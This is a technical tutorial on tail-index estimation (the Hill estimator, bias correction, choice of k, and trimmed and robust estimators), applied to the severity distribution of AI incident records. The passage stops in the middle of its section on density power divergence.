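# Estimating the severity tail of AI incident records with robust tail-index estimators

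## What is a tail index, and why estimate one for AI incidents?

A tail index (γ) measures how fast the probability of an event falls as its size grows. It comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare and very large observations, such as record floods or an insurance claim far larger than any other in a decade. Hydrologists and insurers use it because they have to plan for events larger than any they have seen, and a simple count of past events would put their probability at zero.

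Harm from AI raises the same difficulty. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines an AI incident as an event in which someone alleges harm or near harm and connects an AI system with it. An AI incident database is a collection of such events. The AI Incident Database (AIID) covers cases as different as a wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error and the death of a pedestrian struck by an autonomous car. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that the AIID draws mainly on news and trade media.

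Suppose such a collection gives the severity of several hundred incidents, measured in deaths, dollars or people affected. How likely is an incident a hundred or a thousand times worse than the bad ones already on the list? We can't answer this from incident counts. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, found that use of AI is rising substantially faster than incidents, but it adds that the falling ratio has no bearing on how losses are distributed. The worst incident could keep getting worse even as incidents per user fall. *Dark Speculation* (2025) borrows a simple insurance model for catastrophic AI risk, with one variable for how often events occur and another for how much loss each event causes, and the tail index concerns the second.

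### Exceedance probabilities and order statistics

Let X be the severity of an incident. The exceedance probability at a level x is P(X > x), the chance that an incident turns out worse than x. Within the range of the data, we can estimate this probability by counting. If 12 out of 600 incidents cost more than $10 million, the estimate for that level is 2%. The count is zero at any level beyond the largest recorded incident, whether the true chance is one in a thousand or one in a trillion. To estimate probabilities beyond that point, Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, proposed inferring the shape of the upper tail from the largest observations and then extending it.

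Order statistics are the observations sorted by size, from X(1), the smallest, to X(n), the largest. Tail-index estimators use the largest few, because the rest carry little information about extremes. Smith and Weissman's textbook draft, *Extreme Values*, describes 393 insurance claims made by a multinational oil company over 15 years. The largest claim accounted for 26% of the total cost, and the ten largest for 55%. The other 383 could all have been somewhat bigger or smaller without changing the company's position much.

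### The three types of tail

It is not obvious that ten or fifty large observations should reveal anything about sizes nobody has recorded. The justification is a theorem that Fisher and Tippett first stated and Gnedenko later proved more rigorously. *Minimization I.I.D. Prophet Inequality via Extreme Value Theory* (2024) compares it to the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, approaches a normal distribution whatever distribution the draws came from, so long as the variance is finite. The extreme value theorem concerns the maximum of the draws instead of the average. If the rescaled maximum settles down to any non-trivial limit at all, that limit belongs to a single family, the generalized extreme value distribution:

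H(x) = exp{ −[1 + γ(x − μ)/ψ]^(−1/γ) }

Here μ shifts the curve, ψ stretches it, and γ controls its shape. (At γ = 0 the expression becomes exp{−exp[−(x − μ)/ψ]}. Many authors write ξ for γ and call it the extreme value index.) The sign of γ separates three types of tail:

| Type | γ | What the tail does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto-type (Fréchet) | above 0 | falls like a power of size, x^(−1/γ) | Pareto distribution |
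| Gumbel-type | 0 | eventually falls faster than any power | exponential distribution |
| Weibull-type | below 0 | reaches zero at a finite upper limit | uniform distribution |

A "Weibull-type" tail has a finite maximum, but the Weibull distribution, which engineers use to study how long parts last, has no upper limit and has a Gumbel-type tail. Ghosh (2014), in *Divergence based Robust Estimation of the Tail Index*, lists it under that type with the normal and the log-normal. *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (2026) warns about the clash in names and calls it historical. Smith and Weissman explain that Weibull worked on the strength of materials and treated a system as being as strong as its weakest element, so his distribution describes minima and is the mirror image of the limit that applies to maxima. An analyst who fits a Weibull distribution to AI losses has therefore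 not assumed a largest possible loss, whereas one who reports a Weibull-type tail has.

For incident records it is often more convenient to look at everything above a high threshold u than at the maximum of each year. Pickands proved that the same condition that gives the generalized extreme value distribution for maxima also gives a standard form for the excess over the threshold, the generalized Pareto distribution:

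P(X > u + y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + γy/σ)^(−1/γ)

with σ a scale that depends on u, and e^(−y/σ) in place of the right-hand side when γ = 0. The γ is the same number in both formulas. Analysts usually add a rate to it: the number of incidents above u in a year follows a Poisson distribution, and the size of each follows the generalized Pareto. All of this assumes independent incidents from one unchanging distribution, which is a lot to ask of AI, where both the systems and their uses change from year to year.

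### What the value of γ implies

For a Pareto-type tail, P(X > x) is roughly proportional to x^(−1/γ) when x is large. Dividing P(X > mt) by P(X > t) for a high threshold t cancels the constant, so among incidents larger than t, the share larger than mt is about m^(−1/γ).

| γ | More than 100 times the threshold | More than 1,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a trillion |
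| 0.5 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1.5 | about 1 in 22 | 1 in 100 |

If 50 incidents a year pass the threshold and γ = 0.5, one that exceeds it a thousandfold occurs about once in 20,000 years, which is too rare for most people to plan for. With γ = 1, it occurs about once in 20 years. Small errors in γ also matter, since moving it from 0.5 to 0.6 makes the thousandfold event ten times as likely. In a Gumbel-type tail, such an event is extremely improbable. For an exponential distribution with the threshold at its mean, the probability that an incident past the threshold exceeds it a thousandfold is e^(−999), or about 10^(−434).

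The value of γ also determines whether the mean and variance are finite. The mean of a non-negative quantity equals the area under its exceedance curve, and the area under x^(−1/γ) is finite only when 1/γ > 1. The variance is finite only if the area under x · x^(−1/γ) is too, which requires 1/γ > 2. A Pareto distribution therefore has infinite variance when γ ≥ 0.5 and an infinite mean when γ ≥ 1. If the mean is infinite, the average severity of recorded incidents never settles as the record grows, because occasionally a new incident is large enough to drag it upwards. A heavy tail with a finite mean also makes the average unstable. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), which studied deaths in wars, notes that one extreme observation can make the sample mean jump. Under its model of the tail, the true mean was almost three times the mean of the recorded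 wars for the lower thresholds it tried.

Values this high occur in loss data. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) collects published estimates, including 0.7 to 1.2 for banks' operational losses and 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses. These numbers are Pareto exponents, 1/γ, although the review calls them tail indices, and a smaller exponent means a heavier tail. Converted, they give γ of about 0.8 to 1.4 for the banks and 1.4 to 1.7 for cyber losses. Researchers have also fitted infinite-mean models to deaths in major earthquakes and pandemics, according to *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024).

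Smith and Weissman, however, regard γ above 1 as unrealistic in most applications, though not in all. The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks, because no incident can kill more people than are alive or destroy more wealth than exists. An infinite mean is therefore a property of the fitted curve, not of the harm itself. It indicates that the average depends mostly on where the curve is cut off, far beyond the data. An insurer can still use such a curve because the policy limit sets the cutoff, but someone estimating the expected harm to society from AI has no ready equivalent.

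A negative γ, by contrast, implies that there is a worst case, which can be estimated from the data. Smith and Weissman rework a classic example, the highest flood of each year at Hartford, Connecticut, from 1843 to 1934. The largest value in the record is 30 feet. With γ estimated at −0.26, the estimated maximum is 33.2 feet, and the level with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being exceeded in any year is 30.9 feet. For AI incidents, a negative estimate would imply that nothing much worse than the present record is possible. Accepting that would require a good deal of evidence, and some reason to think that the process behind the incidents is as stable over time as the one behind a river's floods.

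### Choosing k, and what a robust estimator is for

The limit theorem holds far out in the tail, but a list of incidents does not show where the tail begins. The analyst therefore has to choose k, the number of largest observations to use in the estimate. If k is 10, the estimate changes a lot with each new record, while a k of 300 out of 600 biases it by including hundreds of ordinary incidents whose sizes follow some other pattern. Other methods require a similar choice, either of a threshold or of whether to take maxima by month or by year.

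A single error in the records can also change the estimate substantially. Suppose a clerk enters a loss of $2 million as $2 billion, and that loss was already among the 20 largest. The Hill estimator, which averages the log-ratios of the k largest observations to the next largest one, then rises by about 0.35 at k = 20. If the estimate was 0.5 before the error, the estimated probability of the thousandfold event rises from one in a million to about one in 3,500.

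Robust estimators limit the influence of observations that fit poorly with the rest of the data. Statisticians long saw little use for them in extreme value statistics, which studies the large observations that robust statistics tends to play down. Ghosh answers that some large observations are genuine draws from the tail, while others are contamination, meaning data errors or events caused by a factor outside the model. An estimator that resists contamination should describe the genuine tail better.

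A real catastrophe can look just like contamination. Smith and Weissman ask whether the oil company's largest claim, nearly three times the next, should be set aside as an outlier and analysed separately. For AI incidents, the worst case on record may be the most informative one, and an estimator that gives it little weight will make the tail look lighter than it is. Using a robust estimator is therefore no substitute for checking each of the largest entries against its sources.

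Many estimators also assume a particular type of tail. *Nonlinear Reduced-Bias Extreme Value Index Estimators* (2026), for instance, considers only γ above 0, which is reasonable for the environmental extremes it covers. Ghosh objects that the type is rarely known beforehand in practice, and proposes a robust estimator meant for all three types. The objection has some force for AI incidents, because nobody has established their tail type.

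### Has anyone published a tail index for AI incidents?

Searches of the literature up to December 2026 found no published tail index for the severity of AI incidents.

The nearest thing to a tail index for the severity of AI incidents is an exponent for news coverage. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) grouped 264,776 news reports into 54,386 AI incidents and found that the number of reports per incident has a heavy tail, with a power-law exponent of about 2.53. If that exponent describes the exceedance probability, γ is about 0.40 and the variance is finite. If it describes the probability density, which is the more common convention in power-law fitting, the Pareto exponent is 1.53, γ is about 0.65 and the variance is infinite. Under either reading, the exponent measures media attention, which can be greater for a chatbot's embarrassing remark than for a fatal error in a hospital.

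Researchers who study severity itself have mostly used methods other than tail-index estimation. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, a dataset in which a language model rates the severity of AIID incidents. Because they considered numerical severities often noisy or missing, they used only the order of the ratings to measure how concentrated the harm is. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) weighted self-driving incidents by severity level, but 96% of them fell into the two mildest levels and only three were rated "Substantial", which leaves very little data for fitting a tail.

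When a model of AI losses includes a heavy tail, the tail comes from judgment or analogy rather than from data on AI losses. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) considers catastrophes that hit many users of an AI service at once. It finds too few historical losses to estimate how strongly extreme losses occur together, so it uses analogies such as cloud outages. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) adds a generalized Pareto tail to a model of failures in a robotic warehouse. It suggests that experts choose γ by judgment and revise it once the robots have produced some failures.

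## How does the Hill estimator work, and where does it fail?

Bruce Hill proposed his average of log-ratios in 1975, and it is still the most common way to estimate γ for a Pareto-type tail. It is hard to improve on when the data come from an exact Pareto distribution, but it can be badly wrong on other data, sometimes with no visible sign of error.

### Why averaging logarithms works

Suppose that severity follows an exact Pareto distribution above some threshold u:

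P(X > x, given X > u) = (x/u)^(−1/γ)

Now let Y = log(X/u), the log-excess over the threshold (all logarithms here are natural ones). Y is larger than y exactly when X is larger than u·e^y. Putting that value into the formula gives

P(Y > y) = (e^y)^(−1/γ) = e^(−y/γ)

which is an exponential distribution with mean γ. Estimating the tail index therefore comes down to estimating the mean of an exponential distribution, and the maximum likelihood estimate of that mean is simply the average of the observations.

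The point where the tail begins is usually unknown, so Hill put the order statistic X(n−k) in place of u:

H(k) = (1/k) · Σ log[X(n−i+1) / X(n−k)], summed over i = 1 to k

For Pareto data, the threshold's variation from sample to sample causes no trouble, because H(k) has the same distribution as γ times the average of k independent exponential variables, each with mean 1 and variance 1. *Adaptive tail index estimation* (Lederer, Sabourin and Taheri, 2025) explains how this follows from Alfréd Rényi's result about ordered exponential observations. The estimator therefore has mean γ and standard deviation γ/√k. Its typical relative error is about 32% at k = 10, 10% at k = 100 and 3% at k = 1,000.

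For Pareto data, 1/√k is also the Cramér–Rao bound, a lower limit on the relative error of any unbiased estimator. Rácz, Ruppert and Filip (2020), in *Estimation of heavy tails in optical non-linear processes*, compared a popular alternative with that bound. Many physicists fit a straight line to a histogram on logarithmic axes and get the exponent from its slope. In simulations with pure Pareto data, the relative error of the ordinary version of this method was far above the bound, partly because the fit gives the bins at the far right, which contain few observations or none, as much weight as the full ones.

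The variance formula assumes independent observations. *How to Make a Hill Plot* (Drees, de Haan and Resnick, 2000) lists several kinds of dependent data on which the estimator still converges to γ, but dependence can raise its variance above γ²/k. If one cloud outage produces ten AI incident reports, they provide less information than ten separate events would.

### A sample of ten losses

In an invented record, the eleventh-largest loss is $1 million, and the ten larger losses, in $ million, are 3.317, 2.345, 1.915, 1.658, 1.483, 1.354, 1.254, 1.173, 1.106 and 1.049. Because the threshold is 1, each log-excess is the logarithm of the loss. The log-excesses run from 1.199 for the largest loss to 0.048 for the smallest and add up to 4.438. The Hill estimate is their mean, about 0.44. The ten losses are evenly spaced quantiles of a Pareto distribution with γ = 0.5, so the estimate is a little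 low.

The estimated standard deviation is 0.44/√10, or 0.14. The exact distribution of the average is better for so few losses, and it gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.93. Even in this ideal case, ten losses are too few to show whether the variance is finite.

Suppose that someone records the largest loss in the wrong unit, as $3,317 million. Its logarithm rises by log(1,000) = 6.91, the average rises by a tenth of that, and the estimate becomes about 1.13. This one error changes the estimate from one that implies finite variance to one that implies an infinite mean. The confidence interval doesn't account for the error. It now runs from 0.66 to 2.37 and excludes both the original estimate and the true value.

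Multiplying any one of the k largest values by c, for any c above 1, adds log(c)/k to the estimate. In this sample, overstating the largest value by 75% is enough to push the estimate above 0.5, and overstating it by a factor of 260 pushes it above 1. A larger k reduces the effect, so at k = 100 the thousandfold error would add only 0.07. But the logarithm has no upper limit, so one bad record can still raise the estimate by any amount.

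Errors that understate a loss matter less. If the same clerk had entered the largest loss as $3,317, it would have dropped off the list, and the estimate from the nine remaining losses above $1 million would have been 0.36. The estimator is therefore most sensitive to exaggerated losses, which is a drawback for a record built from news reports.

Changing the unit of every loss at once does not affect the Hill estimate, because the ratios between losses stay the same. Gösgens, van Parys and Zwart (2026) point out in *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation* that most estimators used in practice share this property, since otherwise the answer would depend on whether the analyst counted in dollars or in millions of dollars. Mixing units within a dataset, however, changes the ratios and can distort the estimate.

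In *Trimming the Hill estimator*, Bhattacharya, Kallitsis and Stoev (2017) describe the worst case, in which all of the few observations used in the estimate are contaminated. Robust estimators trim the largest values or give them less weight. However, a real loss of $3.3 billion would have moved the Hill estimate exactly as much as the typing error did.

### Bias from a tail that is only roughly Pareto

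Few real distributions are exactly Pareto above any threshold. Most approach the Pareto form gradually, and the faster they do, the more of the largest observations an analyst can safely use.

Statisticians describe the speed with a second-order condition. Let U(t) be the size that an observation exceeds with probability 1/t, so that U(100) is the level only 1% of incidents pass. A Pareto-type tail means that U(tx)/U(t) approaches x^γ as t grows. The second-order condition adds how fast:

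log U(tx) − log U(t) − γ log x ≈ A(t) · (x^ρ − 1)/ρ

The left-hand side measures how far the tail departs from an exact Pareto. The function A(t) shrinks to zero roughly like t^ρ, where ρ is zero or negative. The departure fades quickly when ρ = −2, but when ρ is near 0 it can persist far beyond the range of any realistic sample.

Under this condition, *Nonlinear Reduced-Bias Extreme Value Index Estimators* gives the following approximation, in which Z is a standard normal variable:

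H(k) ≈ γ + γZ/√k + A(n/k)/(1 − ρ)

The middle term is the random error from before, and it shrinks as k grows. The last term is the bias, which grows with k because A(n/k) gets larger as n/k gets smaller. *The coupling method in extreme value theory* (2019) represents the k largest observations, once divided by the threshold, as draws from an exact Pareto distribution, each multiplied by a small distortion factor. The bias is the average distortion on the logarithmic scale.

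An example shows the size of the effect. Let P(X > x) = 1/(1 + x), which is a Pareto distribution with γ = 1 after subtracting 1 from every value. With 1,000 observations, the Hill estimator behaves approximately as follows:

| k | Average Hill estimate (true γ = 1) | Random error, γ/√k |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.005 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 1.05 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 1.39 | 0.04 |
| 900 | 2.56 | 0.03 |

At k = 900 the estimate looks very precise but is more than twice the true value. The best compromise between the two errors is near k = 126, where the typical total error is about 0.11. A simulation in the *Nonlinear Reduced-Bias* study with the same distribution and sample size found almost the same figure.

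The error shrinks slowly as data are added. If ρ = −1, as in this example, the best k grows like n^(2/3) and the error shrinks like n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as many observations. If ρ = −0.25, it takes 64 times as many. The bias can also be negative, depending on the sign of A. Gösgens and colleagues consider negative bias more dangerous because underestimating γ makes catastrophes look rarer than they are.

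An analyst cannot determine the bias in a particular dataset from any of this. *Generalized Rényi statistics* (2024) notes that the second-order condition is a strict assumption that nobody can verify in practice.

### The Hill plot

The traditional way to choose k is to plot H(k) for every possible k and look for a stretch where the curve is roughly level. This Hill plot fluctuates sharply at small k and drifts at large k, and analysts hope to find a plateau in between.

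Drees and colleagues show two Hill plots that work well, one for 5,000 simulated Pareto observations and one for large Danish fire insurance claims. They also show a plot that works poorly, for 5,000 observations from a stable distribution with γ = 5, and write that one "would have to be paranormal" to read off the true value with confidence. They conclude that the plot is most effective when the data are Pareto or very close to it, although analysts need it least in those cases.

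They recommend adding a second plot with k on a logarithmic scale, which gives more space to small values of k, where the bias is low. The logarithmic plot worked better for the stable distribution and for gaps between data packets in a telephone network. For the packet data, it made a γ of about 0.9 plausible. The ordinary plot is better for exact Pareto data. They advise drawing both, since an analyst can't know beforehand which situation applies.

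A Hill plot can also reveal a single extreme value. In the ten-loss sample, the estimates from the correct record are nearly level, at 0.35 for k = 1, 0.42 for k = 5 and 0.44 for k = 10. With the wrong unit, they are 7.25, 1.80 and 1.13. The error adds log(1,000)/k to each estimate, so the curve starts high and falls steeply at first, then more slowly as k increases. A curve with this shape is a good reason to check the largest entry against its source.

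### Letting the data choose k

Reading a plateau by eye is subjective, so researchers have proposed many automatic rules for choosing k. Some estimate ρ from the data and insert it into the formula for the best k. Others use the bootstrap, drawing many smaller samples from the data and choosing the k that performs best across them. Drees and colleagues object that the bootstrap and sequential rules they examined add arbitrary settings of their own, such as the size of the smaller samples. In theory these settings stop mattering as the data grow without limit, but in a finite sample they affect the answer.

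Another popular rule, from Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, fits a Pareto tail with the Hill estimator for each candidate k and measures the largest gap between the fitted and observed distributions above the threshold. It then selects the k with the smallest gap. *Consistency of the PLFit estimator for power-law data* (2020) presents this as a quantitative replacement for judging the Hill plot by eye. However, the rule selects the best-fitting Pareto tail even when none fits well.

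Lederer and colleagues tried to choose k under weaker assumptions. Their rule uses the known size of the random error and needs no estimate of the bias. It starts with a small k, raises it in steps of about 10%, and compares each new estimate with all the earlier ones. It keeps raising k as long as the differences are small enough to be due to chance. When a difference becomes too large, bias is the likely cause, and the rule returns to the last acceptable k.

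They proved that, with high probability, the resulting error is at most about three times the bound for an ideal k that balances bias against random error. The ideal k is unknown, so an analyst can't use this guarantee to calculate a numerical error bound for a particular dataset. In simulations, the rule did better than two older rules on badly behaved distributions and about as well on many others, but one of the older rules did better on the best-behaved distributions.

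Those simulations used 1,000 to 10,000 observations, and the two older rules were limited to values of k of at least 30. No one has shown that these methods work on a collection of AI incidents with only a few dozen documented dollar losses. The choice of k will probably remain a matter of judgment there, so an analyst should at least report the estimate for several values of k.

### Correcting the bias

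Instead of avoiding the bias by keeping k small, one can estimate it and remove it. For a large class of Pareto-type tails, A(t) = γβt^ρ, where β sets the size of the departure from an exact Pareto. The reduced-bias Hill estimator is then

H(k) · [1 − β̂ · (n/k)^ρ̂ / (1 − ρ̂)]

where β̂ and ρ̂ are estimates of β and ρ. In the example above, β = 1 and ρ = −1. Using those true values, the correction at k = 100 turns 1.05 into 1.00, and even at k = 500 it turns 1.39 into 1.04. The analyst can therefore use a larger k and get a smaller random error. In practice β and ρ are unknown, and their estimates have to come from a larger set of observations than the k used for γ, or the correction would add as much error as it removes.

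The *Nonlinear Reduced-Bias* study tested this on simulated data. For the same example distribution with 100 observations, the typical error fell from 0.27 to 0.19. For a Fréchet distribution with γ = 0.5, it fell only from 0.106 to 0.104. The study also introduces more elaborate corrections and concludes that every class of them beats the plain Hill estimator, but with 100 Fréchet observations, all six nonlinear versions had larger errors than plain Hill. These comparisons also used the k that minimized each estimator's error, which can't be found without already knowing γ.

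Its example with real data uses 5,844 daily flows of the river Whiteadder in Britain. An automatic rule chose k = 942 for the Hill estimator, which gave γ = 0.555 with a standard error of 0.018. The reduced-bias version used k = 3,028 and gave 0.545. Across all ten versions compared, the estimates ranged from 0.475 to 0.565, with standard errors between about 0.009 and 0.020. The choice of method could therefore change the estimate by several standard errors and put it on either side of 0.5, the boundary between finite and infinite variance. This happened in a dataset much larger and more uniform than any record of AI losses is likely to be.

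### Tails that are not Pareto-type

So far we have assumed that the tail is Pareto-type, at least in the limit. The Hill estimator depends on this assumption but cannot test it. It averages the logarithms of ratios of larger observations to smaller ones, so the estimate is never negative and is zero only if all k + 1 observations are equal. An analyst who applies it to a Gumbel-type or Weibull-type tail will therefore get a positive number that looks like evidence of a Pareto-type tail.

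The table gives the value that the estimator approaches in a very large sample when it uses a fixed share of the data:

| Distribution | True γ | Hill on the top 10% | Hill on the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Log-normal, σ = 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Exponential | 0 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Uniform, from 0 to 1 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The log-normal row is the most worrying, because the log-normal is a common model for financial losses. Its σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the loss. The true γ is 0, and the mean and variance are finite. Yet an analyst who used the top 10% of losses would report a γ of 0.95, which implies infinite variance and is just below 1, the value at which the mean also becomes infinite.

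The logarithm of a log-normal loss follows a normal distribution, and the part of a normal curve beyond a high threshold looks very much like an exponential one. Over any limited range, the log-excesses therefore look just like those from a Pareto tail. Their average, which is the Hill estimate, falls extremely slowly as the threshold rises. Using only the top one in a million losses would still give 0.39, and getting down to 0.1 would require a threshold that fewer than one loss in 10^88 exceeds.

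Dividing the Hill estimate by its standard error does not test whether the tail is heavy. The standard error equals the estimate divided by √k, so the estimate is always exactly √k standard errors above zero. At k = 100, it is ten standard errors above zero whether the data are Pareto, log-normal or uniform. Reduced-bias versions of the estimator don't solve this, since they also assume that γ is positive.

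An analyst can watch how the estimate changes with k. For a log-normal tail, the Hill plot drifts downwards as k gets smaller, with no lasting plateau. But the plot drifts the same way for a Pareto-type tail when the estimate has a positive bias, and with a few hundred observations, random error can easily hide the difference.

### Adding a constant

The Hill estimator uses ratios of the recorded losses, so multiplying every loss by the same number doesn't change the estimate, but adding the same amount to every loss does. The addition doesn't change the tail index itself, since an extra million dollars is negligible next to a loss of ten billion. But it is large next to a loss of two million, so it affects the estimate when the ratios include losses that small.

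The Hill estimate can change with how losses are accounted for, even when the incidents are the same. If every loss in the ten-loss sample, including the one at the threshold, came with an additional $1 million in legal and investigation costs, counting those costs would lower the estimate from 0.44 to 0.26. If the record instead came from an insurer that listed only the part of each loss above a $500,000 deductible, the estimate would rise from 0.44 to 0.71.

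Rácz, Kertész and Eisler (2009), in *A shift-optimized Hill-type estimator*, studied the effect of the added constant in simulated samples of 10,000 observations with a Pareto exponent of 2.36, or a γ of about 0.42. They used the rule of Clauset et al. to choose k. Even with this many observations and an automatic choice of k, the usable part of the tail became shorter, the estimates became more scattered, and their average moved away from the true value as the constant moved away from zero.

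Their remedy is to estimate the constant as well. For each candidate k, the method finds the shift that makes the tail closest to a straight line on logarithmic axes, then applies the Hill estimator to the shifted data. It keeps the k with the best fit. Across a range of shifts, the estimated Pareto exponents averaged 1.48, 1.97 and 2.46 where the true values were 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5. When the data had no shift to correct, the estimates had more random error than without this step. Aban and Meerschaert instead estimate the shift by maximum likelihood, as another parameter of the model.

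Both methods assume that one constant applies to the whole dataset. A list of AI losses may combine court awards with legal costs, insurance payments net of a deductible, and a company's own estimate of lost revenue. Each would need a different correction, so an analyst would have to put the losses on a common basis before any shift-adjusted estimator could help.

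## How do robust estimators handle outliers in a Pareto-type tail?

One exaggerated loss can push the Hill estimate up by any amount. Robust estimators for Pareto-type tails prevent this in two main ways. Trimming leaves out the largest few observations, while down-weighting keeps every observation but gives little weight to those that are improbable under the Pareto model.

Both methods seem to discard the data that extreme value statistics is about. Dell'Aquila and Embrechts (2006) responded to this objection in *Extremes and robustness*. They argued that many estimation procedures lose their good properties when the true distribution differs even slightly from the assumed one, and that robust methods give a skilled analyst useful extra information. This is a reason to want a robust estimator, but it doesn't show that one can work. Bhattacharya and colleagues concede in their first paper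 on trimming that the problem looks ill-posed, because the tail index describes the far end of a distribution, and if the observations there are corrupt, little seems to be left to estimate it from.

### What the largest loss contributes

Let L(1) be the largest loss, L(2) the second largest, and so on down to L(k+1), which serves as the threshold. The scaled log-spacings are

S(i) = i · log[L(i) / L(i+1)], for i = 1 to k

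The log-excesses in an exact Pareto tail are exponential and therefore memoryless, so for the i losses larger than L(i+1), the log-excesses over L(i+1) are again exponential with mean γ. The gap between log L(i) and log L(i+1) is the smallest of these i independent log-excesses, so its mean is γ/i. Multiplying the gap by i gives S(i), which is exponential with mean γ. The S(i) are also independent of one another.

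The Hill estimate is the average of S(1) to S(k). The largest loss affects only S(1), which is one of k equally informative numbers. Leaving out S(1) reduces precision about as much as having one fewer loss in the record.

This answers the objection only if the tail is Pareto all the way up. If the tail becomes heavier at the very top, the change shows only in the largest losses, and an estimator that leaves them out will miss it.

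### The trimmed Hill estimator

Suppose the largest k0 losses are suspect. Bhattacharya, Kallitsis and Stoev (2018), in *Data-adaptive trimming of the Hill estimator and detection of outliers*, average the remaining log-spacings:

trimmed Hill = [S(k0+1) + … + S(k)] / (k − k0)

In the ten-loss sample from the previous section, the unit error changes S(1) from 0.35 to 7.25 and does not change the other nine values. With k0 = 1, the estimate is 0.45 with or without the error.

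Deleting the largest loss and applying the ordinary Hill formula to the other nine would give 0.36. That estimate is biased because it ignores that a tenth loss was larger than all nine. Deleting the top 10 of 100 Pareto losses and treating the other 90 as the complete tail makes the estimate 25% too low on average. The trimmed estimator avoids this bias because it still counts the deleted losses, without using their sizes.

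Brazauskas and Serfling (2000) had already compared trimmed estimators with several others for efficiency and robustness against large outliers in *Robust and Efficient Estimation of the Tail Index*. Bhattacharya and colleagues found the weights that minimize the variance, which are the equal weights on the log-spacings in the formula above.

An estimator's breakdown point is the largest share of bad observations it can tolerate before they can move the estimate arbitrarily far. Bhattacharya and colleagues use a stricter version, the strict upper breakdown point, which is the share of the sample, counted from the top, whose values have no effect on the estimate. It is k0/n for the trimmed Hill estimator and zero for the ordinary Hill estimator.

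The trimmed Hill estimator protects against outliers with little loss of precision. For an exact Pareto sample of size n, no unbiased estimator that leaves out the k0 largest values can have a variance below γ²/(n − k0). The trimmed Hill estimator has a variance of γ²/(n − k0 − 1). With 100 observations and five trimmed, that is γ²/94, against a lower limit of γ²/95.

The protection ends abruptly, however, when more than k0 values are bad. If the two largest losses in the ten-loss sample both had the unit error, trimming one would give an estimate of 1.99, worse than the ordinary Hill estimate of 1.83. The second bad loss dominates S(2), and the factor of 2 in that spacing magnifies its effect.

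### Finding the outliers automatically

An analyst rarely knows how many of the largest values are wrong. One can plot the trimmed estimate against k0 and look for a kink, since the estimate should change sharply until all the bad values are gone and then level off. Bhattacharya and colleagues also turned this into a test that chooses k0 automatically. It compares each log-spacing with those below it, using the ratio

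T(i) = [S(i+1) + … + S(k)] / [S(i) + … + S(k)]

If all these spacings come from one Pareto tail, T(i) raised to the power k − i is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the value of γ. A result very close to 0 means S(i) is suspiciously large, and one very close to 1 means it is suspiciously small. The test starts near the threshold and works upwards until it reaches the first significant result, then treats L(i) and everything larger as outliers.

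The procedure runs many tests, so it divides an overall false alarm rate, usually 5%, among them. It uses stricter cutoffs further from the top so it seldom discards nearly the whole tail by chance. In simulations without outliers, it raised a false alarm in 3.9% to 5.6% of samples.

For the thousandfold error in the ten-loss sample, the test value is 0.0001, well below the lower cutoff of about 0.005 for the largest loss. The test flags that loss and gives the trimmed estimate of 0.45. If the clerk had overstated the loss only tenfold, the value would be 0.011 and the test would miss the error. The estimate would stay at 0.67, wrongly implying infinite variance. With so few losses, an error in the largest one has to be about eighteenfold before the test detects it.

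The study's simulations show the same weakness in larger samples. With 500 Pareto observations and γ = 2, the researchers multiplied the gaps between the ten largest values and the eleventh by a constant. When the constant was 1,000, the test found 10.03 outliers on average. When the constant was 10, which is not a very unusual exaggeration in such a heavy tail, the test found only 3.86 on average, and the number varied widely from sample to sample.

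The automatic estimator did much better than its competitors when there were many large outliers. One competitor, the generalized median, computes the estimate for many small subsets of the data and takes the median of the results. Another limits the influence of each observation. Both require the analyst to decide in advance how much efficiency to give up for robustness. With 100 observations, the versions set to 94% efficiency broke down at 15 or more outliers, and those set to 78% broke down at 30 or more. When there were 50 outliers, the automatic estimator found 49.5 on average.

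These results come from exact Pareto samples, where nearly all the observations are usable. The test also found nearly all ten outliers over a wide range of k in samples of 1,000 observations from two distributions that approach the Pareto form only gradually. But the theory requires k0 to be small relative to k, and controlling the test's false alarm rate can require a smaller k than is best for estimating γ.

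### Soil samples and insurance claims

Researchers often test robust tail estimators on soil calcium measurements from the Condroz region of Belgium. Bhattacharya and colleagues used the samples with a pH between 7 and 7.5 and set k to 85. Their test identified six outliers, which earlier studies had also found from plots. The ordinary Hill estimates were much higher than the trimmed ones, and deleting the six values gave much lower ones.

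The agreement on six outliers is encouraging, but the test shows only that these values don't continue the Pareto pattern of the rest. It doesn't show that the measurements were wrong, because a few fields may really have had that much calcium, perhaps for a reason that doesn't apply to the others.

A second example, which is harder to interpret, comes from a French insurer's claim payments for 2006. With k set to 130, the test flagged about 33 outliers. This time the largest payments were smaller than expected under the Pareto pattern, so trimming raised the estimate to around 2. Bhattacharya and colleagues warn that ignoring such outliers can lead an insurer to severely underestimate its tail.

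But 33 of 130 is about a quarter of the tail, and a γ of 2 implies an infinite mean. It seems at least as likely that the Pareto pattern ends where these 33 payments begin, for example because policies limit what the insurer pays. In that case they are the real tail, and the trimmed estimate describes only the payments below them. A large number of flagged values is a reason to doubt the Pareto model before the data.

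### Giving improbable values less weight

Trimming either ignores a value completely or trusts it completely. Most recent robust estimators avoid this choice by using density power divergence, a measure of misfit that Basu and colleagues introduced in 1998. For data with density f and a model with density g, it is

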